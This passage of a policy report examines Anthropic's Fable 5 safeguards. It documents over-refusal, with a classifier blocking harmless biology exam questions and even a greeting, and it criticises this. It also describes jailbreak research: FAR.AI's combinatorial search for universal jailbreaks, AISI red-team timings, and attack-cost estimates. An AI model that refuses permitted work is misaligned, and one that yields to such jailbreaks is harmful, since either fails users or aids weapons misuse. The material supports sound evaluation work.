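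- 8 in college medicine
- none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics

The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects were tested, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. The test also doesn't establish that Fable 5 blocked school biology more readily than virology, because with 15 questions each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the school biology questions were typical, the test does rule out a low block rate for that subject, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%. The clean result for computer security covers only exam knowledge, so it doesn't conflict with engineers' complaints about practical work.

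Individual reports fit this pattern. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 refused even "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The Understanding AI article reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the next day. Such anecdotes can't establish how often this happened, and Anthropic can retune a classifier overnight, but they show that the early filter reacted to more than weapons research.

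The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a mistaken block less disruptive, but programs that call Fable 5 directly get the fallback only if the developer sets it up. In the exam test, each block returned an error, and according to the test's write-up, one such error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents.

### The rewritten biology classifier

Anthropic had expected most of these biology blocks. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was available nowhere else. This let programmers and office workers use the model sooner, while biologists had to wait. Anthropic later explained that it would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

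Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because medicine often uses dangerous materials. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A filter that blocks anything about toxins or growing viruses therefore also blocks useful research.

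In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the filter with a retrained classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe the permitted uses in much more detail and consulted experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work.

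This is good evidence that many of the original blocks were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the new filter is equally safe, because Anthropic's check that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research with both good and bad uses is less precise than a measured miss rate. Professional biologists gained little, since the new filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

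Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards a month later. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from new rules that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities in source code, although it still may not write exploits or carry out penetration tests. The new rules help defenders, but they also mean that the 60% figure does not measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

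### Trusted access as the developers' reply

For people who need more than the public model allows, developers offer trusted access, which depends on checking the sender instead of the request.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could secure their software. The partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. In June participants could move to Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was still available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. By November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, organisations could apply for Mythos through two expanded programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the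 life sciences.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, describes three levels of access as of early December 2026:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
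| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. The contractor Persona holds the ID images, and Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. Applicants also describe their security work and accept rules about how their staff log in. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of relevant experience. For example, a small testing firm without formal accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new organisation together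 with the US government. Glasswing members move to this level without a new review for current models.

Participants normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This burdens anyone who works with confidential code. A similar rule already limits outside scrutiny of Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation if that meant handing over its private questions. Anthropic has eased the rule for some customers. Its *Cyber Use Case* form of April 2026 excluded organisations whose contracts barred Anthropic from retaining data. By October, organisations with such an exemption for Fable or Mythos could keep it while in the programme. Anthropic also plans a system that stores the data on cloud servers the customer controls.

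Õunapuu had read the requirements and objected to the wait, the loss of data exemptions and the demand for ID. The objection to the wait is weaker now that Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access requests within two days. The objection about data was too broad, because some customers are exempt from that loss. The objection to ID still holds, because an engineer who wants to repair a company's own product has to show a passport or similar document to get help that the public model should already give, according to Anthropic's own list.

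### Who trusted access leaves out

The programme serves established security teams best. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users, and it covers much of the work that the public model interrupts. Specialist testing firms can apply for more access. But Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users while it refines them.

Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which doesn't permit them to write exploits, even to demonstrate flaws. Security companies need separate approval to use the programme for clients, and they can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. Free-plan users are excluded. In an October version of the guide, Anthropic adds that it considers an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also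 more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm could therefore be refused because of where it operates or whom it serves.

When Anthropic announced wider support for scientists, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus models for the time being, and that it had enrolled the first participants in its life-sciences programme. OpenAI runs similar schemes. It requires applicants for life-sciences access to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges in describing it that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. A student or a self-employed biologist would struggle to meet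 these conditions.

Each company also runs its own checks. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's cyber programme after enrolling in OpenAI's. A specialist may accept the extra paperwork, but an engineer with one flaw to fix will probably switch models, as Õunapuu did.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, trusted access verified the users behind 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks and they had no more trouble. Honest users would then face only a fifth as many wrong blocks, though the remaining 1,000 would still make up 91% of all blocks. That large improvement is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that most wrong blocks fall on professionals who can and will apply. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes helps everyone without asking for identification, so the August revision probably did more for students and patients than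 any verification scheme could.

Verification also can't establish a person's intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic published case studies of how people had misused its models, and *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports that scientists were among them. This supports the developers' caution about biology, since a request from a trained scientist can be a real threat. It also shows a limit of trusted access, because a scientist in a state weapons programme may have a real degree, a laboratory and a plausible research purpose. Retaining data may help the company notice misuse after approval, which is a reason to keep that condition even though many honest applicants dislike it.

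## The case for one binding standard and the case for flexible rules

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves how strict their filters are, whom they vet and when to relax a rule. In 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress drafted bills that would let the government make some of these decisions.

Supporters of a binding standard want a public authority to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs and to hold every developer to it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and allies including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI wrote to the Senate asking for compulsory independent audits and mandatory standards from "the government, not AI companies". Others want developers to stay free to change their safeguards as attacks change, under voluntary commitments or a law that sets only general duties. The White House has favoured light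 regulation, which delighted founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

### Why one careful company may not be enough

An attacker can choose among models, so one company's spending on safeguards may only send the attacker to another company's model. Suppose five models are equally useful for a harmful project. Four cost $50,000 to jailbreak and the fifth costs $300, roughly what FAR.AI spent to break Gemini or Grok. The attacker will spend $300 on the fifth, even if the other four companies make their models ten times harder to break. If the fifth company instead matches the other four's current safeguards, the attacker has to spend $50,000. A rule that covers the fifth company therefore does more good than any further effort by the other four. But if the rule doesn't cover a sixth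 model, because anyone can download it or its developer is abroad, the attacker will use that one.

Protection varies between leading companies. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes the results of its jailbreak tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would obtain help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the best companies lacked independent oversight and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency, but its evidence predates all of today's leading models.

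Another argument for a binding standard is that companies judge their own work. METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies have a similar structure, with thresholds at which a dangerous ability requires new protections, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes the changes, so outsiders can see them, but because the policy is voluntary, it needs no one else's approval to make them.

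Relying on a company's good judgment also leaves the government unprepared when it disagrees with the company. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected defenders an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Fable 5 came out two months later, officials feared people could get around its safeguards, but they had no standing procedure and improvised. Anthropic might have been better off with a known rule than with a sudden order to suspend its product.

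Buyers also can't compare what companies tell them. Anthropic reports how long testers spent attacking its safeguards, while OpenAI reports a safety score. Even if both figures are accurate, a hospital choosing between the two companies couldn't tell from them which model is harder to misuse.

### GovAI's proposal for comparable claims

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, addressed this problem in 2026 with *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The report makes seven recommendations to developers under four principles:

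| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | 1. Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
| Accounting for the deployment environment | 3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model, not once per model. |
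| Treating safeguards as dynamic | 4. Specify how requirements tighten as biological uplift grows within a capability tier. 5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and changes. |
| Preserving legitimate scientific use | 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science. 7. Add compensating oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions. |

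Fable 5 shows why these details matter. A false-positive rate on shared biology questions would have shown at launch how often the model blocked harmless ones, which Anthropic's overall average hid. The second recommendation distinguishes jailbreaks that leave the model's ability intact from those that damage it. The third matters because one result could not describe both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

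These recommendations mostly concern disclosure. They would let a buyer see that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's, but they wouldn't stop the company with weaker safeguards from selling its model. A regulator would still have to choose a pass mark. GovAI's earlier standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which drew on advice from 23 experts, is also about reporting, specifically for tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology.

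GovAI acknowledges that current tests focus on the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It therefore outlines questions for examiners to ask about every layer of the system, and sketches how to combine the answers into "safeguard levels". These levels would help someone judge whether a deployment is safe enough against a given type of attacker.

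The method of combining scores for different safeguards matters. Suppose a deployment scores 9 out of 10 for its classifiers and 1 out of 10 for its account checks. The average is 5, which hides how a banned user can return within minutes under another name. The lowest score is 1, which ignores the protection the classifiers provide. Rating the deployment separately against each type of attacker is more informative. The same deployment might be adequate against a novice who gives up after ten attempts but inadequate against a group with hundreds of accounts.

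### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, would have the government decide how much protection is enough. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard classifications and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

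Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and test during development whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions. The proposal also provides for civil liability and penalties when a company knowingly conceals serious risks, recklessly ignores warning signs or misrepresents its system's safety. The liability and penalty provisions deal with AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so they may not apply to the maker of a public chatbot.

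The six-month deadline looks optimistic. Inspectors can measure the type and amount of radioactive material that largely determine a nuclear facility's hazard category. A model's hazard depends on uplift, which researchers have to estimate from experiments. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar objection to a federal blueprint from OpenAI, whose most important requirements relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The institute expected these to take years to put in place. Agencies could still publish a rough scale sooner, since laboratories find the biosafety levels useful even though there are only four.

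*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how resident examiners might work at a company called Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve examiners work at the company permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks, and read its test results and red-team reports. They don't run the company or approve its research. Because they are there every day, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two.

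Separate specialists from a national laboratory test each new model before the company uses it internally. They get 45 days' notice and have 30 days to run tests the company has never seen. In the story, they find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests had shown, which puts it over a threshold in the company's published policy. Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy and may not use the model internally while carrying it out.

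In the scenario, outsiders check the company's grade and hold it to its own policy, which addresses the complaint that companies grade themselves. The specialists test a version of the model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, which tells them how much protection it needs. But someone still has to attack the finished product to find out how well its safeguards work.

### The case for room to change

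The large developers are asking governments to regulate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts and deployers to secure the systems they control. It calls for safeguards that everyone can agree on now, and stricter rules as people learn from experience and models improve. Anthropic, which says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", has proposed a bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It wants governments to build on standards that industry is already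 developing but keep authority over the requirements.

For these companies, the dispute is mostly about how detailed the rules should be and whose practices those rules should start from. The companies know the most about what works, but they also have an interest in the outcome, because a company whose current practice becomes the legal standard has little to change.

The best argument for flexible rules is that attacks and defences change faster than laws. If a legislature had written Anthropic's 2025 classifier design into law, developers would have had to keep using it even after Anthropic produced, within about a year, a design that caught more attacks and cost far less to run. Industry experts were also unsure what to prescribe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because how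 to measure their resistance to new attacks was still being researched.

This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a method, but weaker against rules about results, which a new design can satisfy as well as an old one. Regulators can also revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. In the Unicorn story, a new minimum standard takes effect at once and companies have 60 days to update their policies. Even that is too slow for a jailbreak that spreads in an afternoon, so developers would have to keep patching daily under any system. A standard could require them to patch within a fixed time.

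Companies might also train their models to pass a published test. A model could learn to refuse the test's questions but still answer similar ones. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and has still tested 54 models for resistance to chemical and biological misuse. But a company that fails a private test can't easily check whether the examiner made a mistake, so a regulator would need a way to hear appeals without revealing the questions.

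Rules can also lead companies to write good documents instead of building good safeguards. METR (2025) published a free template for a company safety policy, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A regulator who checked only paperwork might accept a similar policy.

### Secrecy, small firms and state laws

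If the public learns that one model gives way to jailbreaks four times as often as another, buyers can avoid it, but attackers can also target it. Secrecy does little to protect the weakest models, since an attacker can discover the weakness for a few hundred dollars. It protects more when a flaw took experts months to find. A sensible rule would make jailbreak success rates public but keep the working technique confidential at least until the developer has fixed the flaw. The fictional regulator in the Unicorn story goes further and keeps the whole dispute private, which denies attackers a hint but also leaves customers unaware that the company had misjudged its model.

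Heavy duties may also favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A compliance bill of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. The fictional law covers Unicorn only because its next training run exceeds a computing threshold and it spent well over $100 million on training the year before. But an exempt developer may then offer the model with the weakest safeguards, which attackers would choose. The exemption is safe only if the models it covers are too limited to give attackers serious help, and the threshold would have to be updated as capable models become cheaper to train.

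Developers also dislike having to follow different rules in different states. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this patchwork is costly and confusing, and that any federal law should override it. Londono wants the federal rule to be the only one, whereas the coalition wants Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a compromise from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A single federal rule is easier to follow, but if Congress makes it too weak, states cannot add stronger protections.

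### Setting the outcome and leaving the method open

A law can require a result and let each developer decide how to achieve it. In September 2026, US senators were considering a version called a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

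A rule that requires "reasonable steps" can keep its meaning as technology changes, but a developer can't be sure in advance which steps will count. A numerical target is clearer. For example, a regulator might require that fewer than one in 1,000 jailbreak attempts produce real help with a biological weapon. The developer could meet the target with classifiers, probes, account checks or something not yet invented.

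Rules that require a result give developers more freedom than rules that require a method, but they give examiners much more work. An examiner enforcing a method can check that a classifier is running, while one enforcing a result has to try to break the system. The examiner needs about 3,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts, because a system with exactly that rate would resist all 3,000 about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the developer offers the model in five configurations, the examiner needs 15,000 attempts, and a major update may mean starting again. The attempts also have to be as skilful as those of real attackers, since 3,000 failures by an amateur are poor evidence that an expert would fail.

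Few people can break the best-defended models, and developers and testing firms compete to hire them. Unicorn is the twelfth company covered by its fictional law. If each of the twelve had a resident team of ten to twelve examiners, the government would need 120 to 144 of them, plus the visiting specialists. The examiners would need enough access to test account monitoring as well as the model's answers, and enough independence to fail a company they see every day.

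Whether a binding standard would work better than flexible rules depends on four questions of fact:

- Measurement: can tests show that a safeguard is good enough? If they can't, examiners have no sound basis for enforcing a result.
- Severity: can people agree on when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on? The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, but a rule also needs a point at which someone must respond.
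- Weaker alternatives: how much harm can an attacker do with a less protected model? The more such models can do, the less a standard for the leading products achieves.
- Agreement between countries: can governments with different laws and interests require similar protection and trust each other's tests? If they can't, developers outside the agreement may supply what those inside it have to block.

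## Whether tests can show that a safeguard is good enough

In July 2026 two groups of testers published results that can both be right, although they seemed to conflict. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the networking company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five exchanges. Their success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. Two days later FAR.AI announced that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had held up against every attack it ran, meaning that it had found no universal jailbreak for either. Cisco measured how often attacks succeeded, whereas FAR.AI looked for a single technique that would work on most harmful requests in a domain.

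A regulator that wants to enforce a result has to choose a measure first, and each of the usual ones leaves something out.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test requests on which a jailbreak obtains real help | How many times an attacker can retry |
| Number of universal jailbreaks | Reusable techniques that pass a set threshold | Techniques that fall just short, and how alike the successful ones are |
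| Expert hours to a first break | Time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak | The role of luck, and how long a novice would take |
| Cost to find a break | Money spent on queries before one works | Labour, and the cost of building the tools |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks | Which users it blocks |

An attack success rate means little unless the tester reports how many attempts it allows. In Gray Swan's November 2026 tests, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of obtaining help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. AISI's 2024 figure of 90 to 100% allowed five attempts per question, so it isn't comparable to Gray Swan's single-attempt rates.

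Counts of universal jailbreaks depend just as heavily on the threshold. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Anthropic required answers to all eight of its questions when it tested its 2026 classifiers. A jailbreak with a 75% chance on each question would answer all eight only about 10% of the time (0.75⁸), so FAR.AI could call it universal while Anthropic usually would not. A count also weights jailbreaks equally even when they do very different amounts of harm, a problem that the severity rating described by Ferreira is meant to address.

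A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first four measures. For this reason, the safety index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December tests models on both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. It averages the two results, giving more weight to refusals. Models with the same average can still behave very differently. If refusals counted for 70% of the score, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only half of the harmless ones would score 85, and so would a model that got 85% of both right. A hospital would probably want the second model for its staff, while a government worried about weapons might prefer the first.

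SecureBio reports the two results separately. Its BioTIER test has 542 prompts, written by specialists with doctorates, in three groups: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracked models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores barely changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. GovAI wants developers to report false-positive rates on a shared set of questions, and this result suggests that those reports should be dated and regularly updated.

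### What the UK institute found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The information these jailbreaks obtained was nearly as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. Because every system eventually failed, a pass-or-fail test could not distinguish better safeguards from worse ones, so AISI compared how much effort it took to jailbreak each system.

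AISI's best-known comparison involves two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the older model answer biological misuse requests. For the newer model, experts had to invent a universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI rounds the difference to 40-fold and expects a novice to need far longer.

The direction of this change is more certain than its size. If testers have a constant chance of success in each hour of work, a single search that took seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about two hours to 280. The ratio between two single searches is even less certain, and an observed ratio of 42 would fit a true ratio as low as 1.1 or as high as about 1,600. These results therefore don't establish that safeguards improve 40-fold every six months. The better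 evidence of progress is that a trick already in circulation worked on the older model, while breaking the newer one required original research.

AISI also found very uneven protection:

- Some recent systems gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.
- The same model was usually much easier to break outside biology, partly because developers build some classifiers for one type of harm only. Even within a type, some models answered certain malicious requests with no jailbreak at all.
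- Open-weight models were the hardest to defend. Davies estimates that they are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

An examiner can't assume that a new model is well protected because it is capable, or because its developer's other products are well protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attackers in a public contest, and capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

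Newer figures are scattered, and AISI had published no second edition of its trends report by late November 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, AISI's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A year earlier, six hours would have been a good result for a safeguard even in biology, so OpenAI's protection against hacking requests had probably improved a lot. The team had still found major gaps in every leading model it tested. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't compile a full series of figures.

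### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Comparing models fairly requires testing them all with the same attacks. In FAR.AI's July 2026 study, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team randomly selected 1,000 combinations, which it calls variants, and one experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more from blocks that tend to work in practice.

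The team tried to get help with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, whatever the sender's motive. Two outside specialists rated each of these and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same methods often have industrial uses. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose, and no specialist reviewed them. The team used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it gave substantial help, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details the team had listed in advance.

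Running all 1,500 variants on every request for four models would have taken more than two million attempts. The team screened the variants in three stages instead, separately for each model and domain:

1. It tried every variant on 8 requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 4.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. It ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as universal jailbreaks.

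The opening stage took about 240,000 attempts. It probably discarded few good jailbreaks, because a variant that the grader would pass 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing on at least 4 of 8 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
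| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

The table counts a variant as working if it was universal in at least one domain. On the two weaker models, expertise greatly raised the share of variants that worked, from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The red-teamer mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search, so low-effort random testing can find the domains where a model is weak but will badly underestimate how weak it is there.

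The team had tested four models two weeks earlier. It found no universal jailbreak for two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic. The expert-built variants included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer Grok was no better or worse than the old one.

### Where the weaker models held

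Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. FAR.AI's baseline tests suggest a reason. When the team sent requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's service rejected at least 97% of the biological ones before the model wrote anything, but none of those about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear weapons. Grok's service rejected more than 80% of the biological requests and none about explosives or cyberattacks. Both companies evidently filtered biological requests and relied mainly on the model's own refusals in other domains. A buyer who saw only one score for each model would not see this difference between domains.

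Those refusals were also less reliable on Grok. The team sent each request ten times, as a frustrated user with no special skill might. Grok gave real help at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests, 7 of which were about radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each helped with one, and Fable 5 with none.

Fable 5's service rejected all 360 requests before the model answered. The timing makes this less impressive, because FAR.AI tested the service in the week of 13 July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology, including exam questions. FAR.AI also sent no harmless requests, so its study can't show whether the filter blocks only harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more informative. Its service rejected fewer than a fifth of the chemical, radiological and explosives requests before the model answered, yet no variant became a universal jailbreak in those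 domains. The model's training, or checks on its replies, must have stopped the rest.

### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These averages exclude labor and the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's tools. The lowest figure in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is $24, for cyber requests to Grok.

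The study also estimates costs for an attacker who behaves more as a real one might, trying one variant at a time, testing it on 8 requests, confirming a promising one on about 100 and stopping at the first that works. The calculation adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten separate ideas. By this estimate, breaking Grok's cyber safeguards costs $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick check and tests every variant in full.

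The same safeguard can therefore cost $24 or $954 to break, depending on how the cost is calculated. The ranking of models is much steadier. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings for the imaginary attacker, including the threshold for a universal jailbreak, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two were far more expensive. The figures are useful for comparing models but are poor estimates of what an attack would actually cost. A regulator should not, for example, decide that a $10,000 figure is safe because few criminals would pay that much.

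The $14,200 figure is a lower limit. It is the same for Grok's biological safeguards as for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of either defence. It also comes from the imaginary attacker's method, while the $58 is an average of real spending. When both figures are calculated with the imaginary attacker's method, the gap between Grok and the limit is still roughly 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the domain.

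### What zero successes can show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 variants at random from the pool and none of them works. If a proportion p of the pool would work, the chance of drawing 1,000 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the variants in the pool would work. Gemini's rate in the same pool was 1.8%, so finding no successes in 1,000 draws is good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist these attacks better than Gemini does.

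Universal jailbreaks could still exist, even in this pool. With 100 million possible combinations, a rate just under 0.3% would leave almost 300,000 that work. The limit also doesn't apply to attacks built from other blocks. The 500 expert-built variants help because they concentrate on the blocks most likely to succeed, but they reflect the judgment of one red-teamer. FAR.AI had that person spread them evenly across 23 basic strategies instead of specialising, and didn't tune them to any model.

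The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left them out because each one needs its own long search against the live model, which would be impractical to repeat across so many requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026 is one of the attacks they excluded.

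The omission could explain why FAR.AI and AISI got such different results, because a skilled team that can adjust its approach for six hours is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI's newest chatbot in May, which AISI's team took six hours to break, was probably GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 at the end of June. However, OpenAI may have fixed the flaw between the two tests, and the news report doesn't specify that AISI's jailbreak was universal.

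FAR.AI allows for this in the Minimal Standard for Safeguards it published with the results. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably obtain usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer could do this, because competitors already run the necessary defences and have described them publicly. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its developer could have provided. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health," since a model may pass and still be insecure.

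This is a sensible use of a cheap test. A government could refuse to buy any model that fails and have its few expert testers examine only those that pass. The test will become easier to pass over time, though, because FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted report and they can train their filters on these attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change. The July results also predate Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so a buyer choosing among the current flagship models needs newer tests.

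### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

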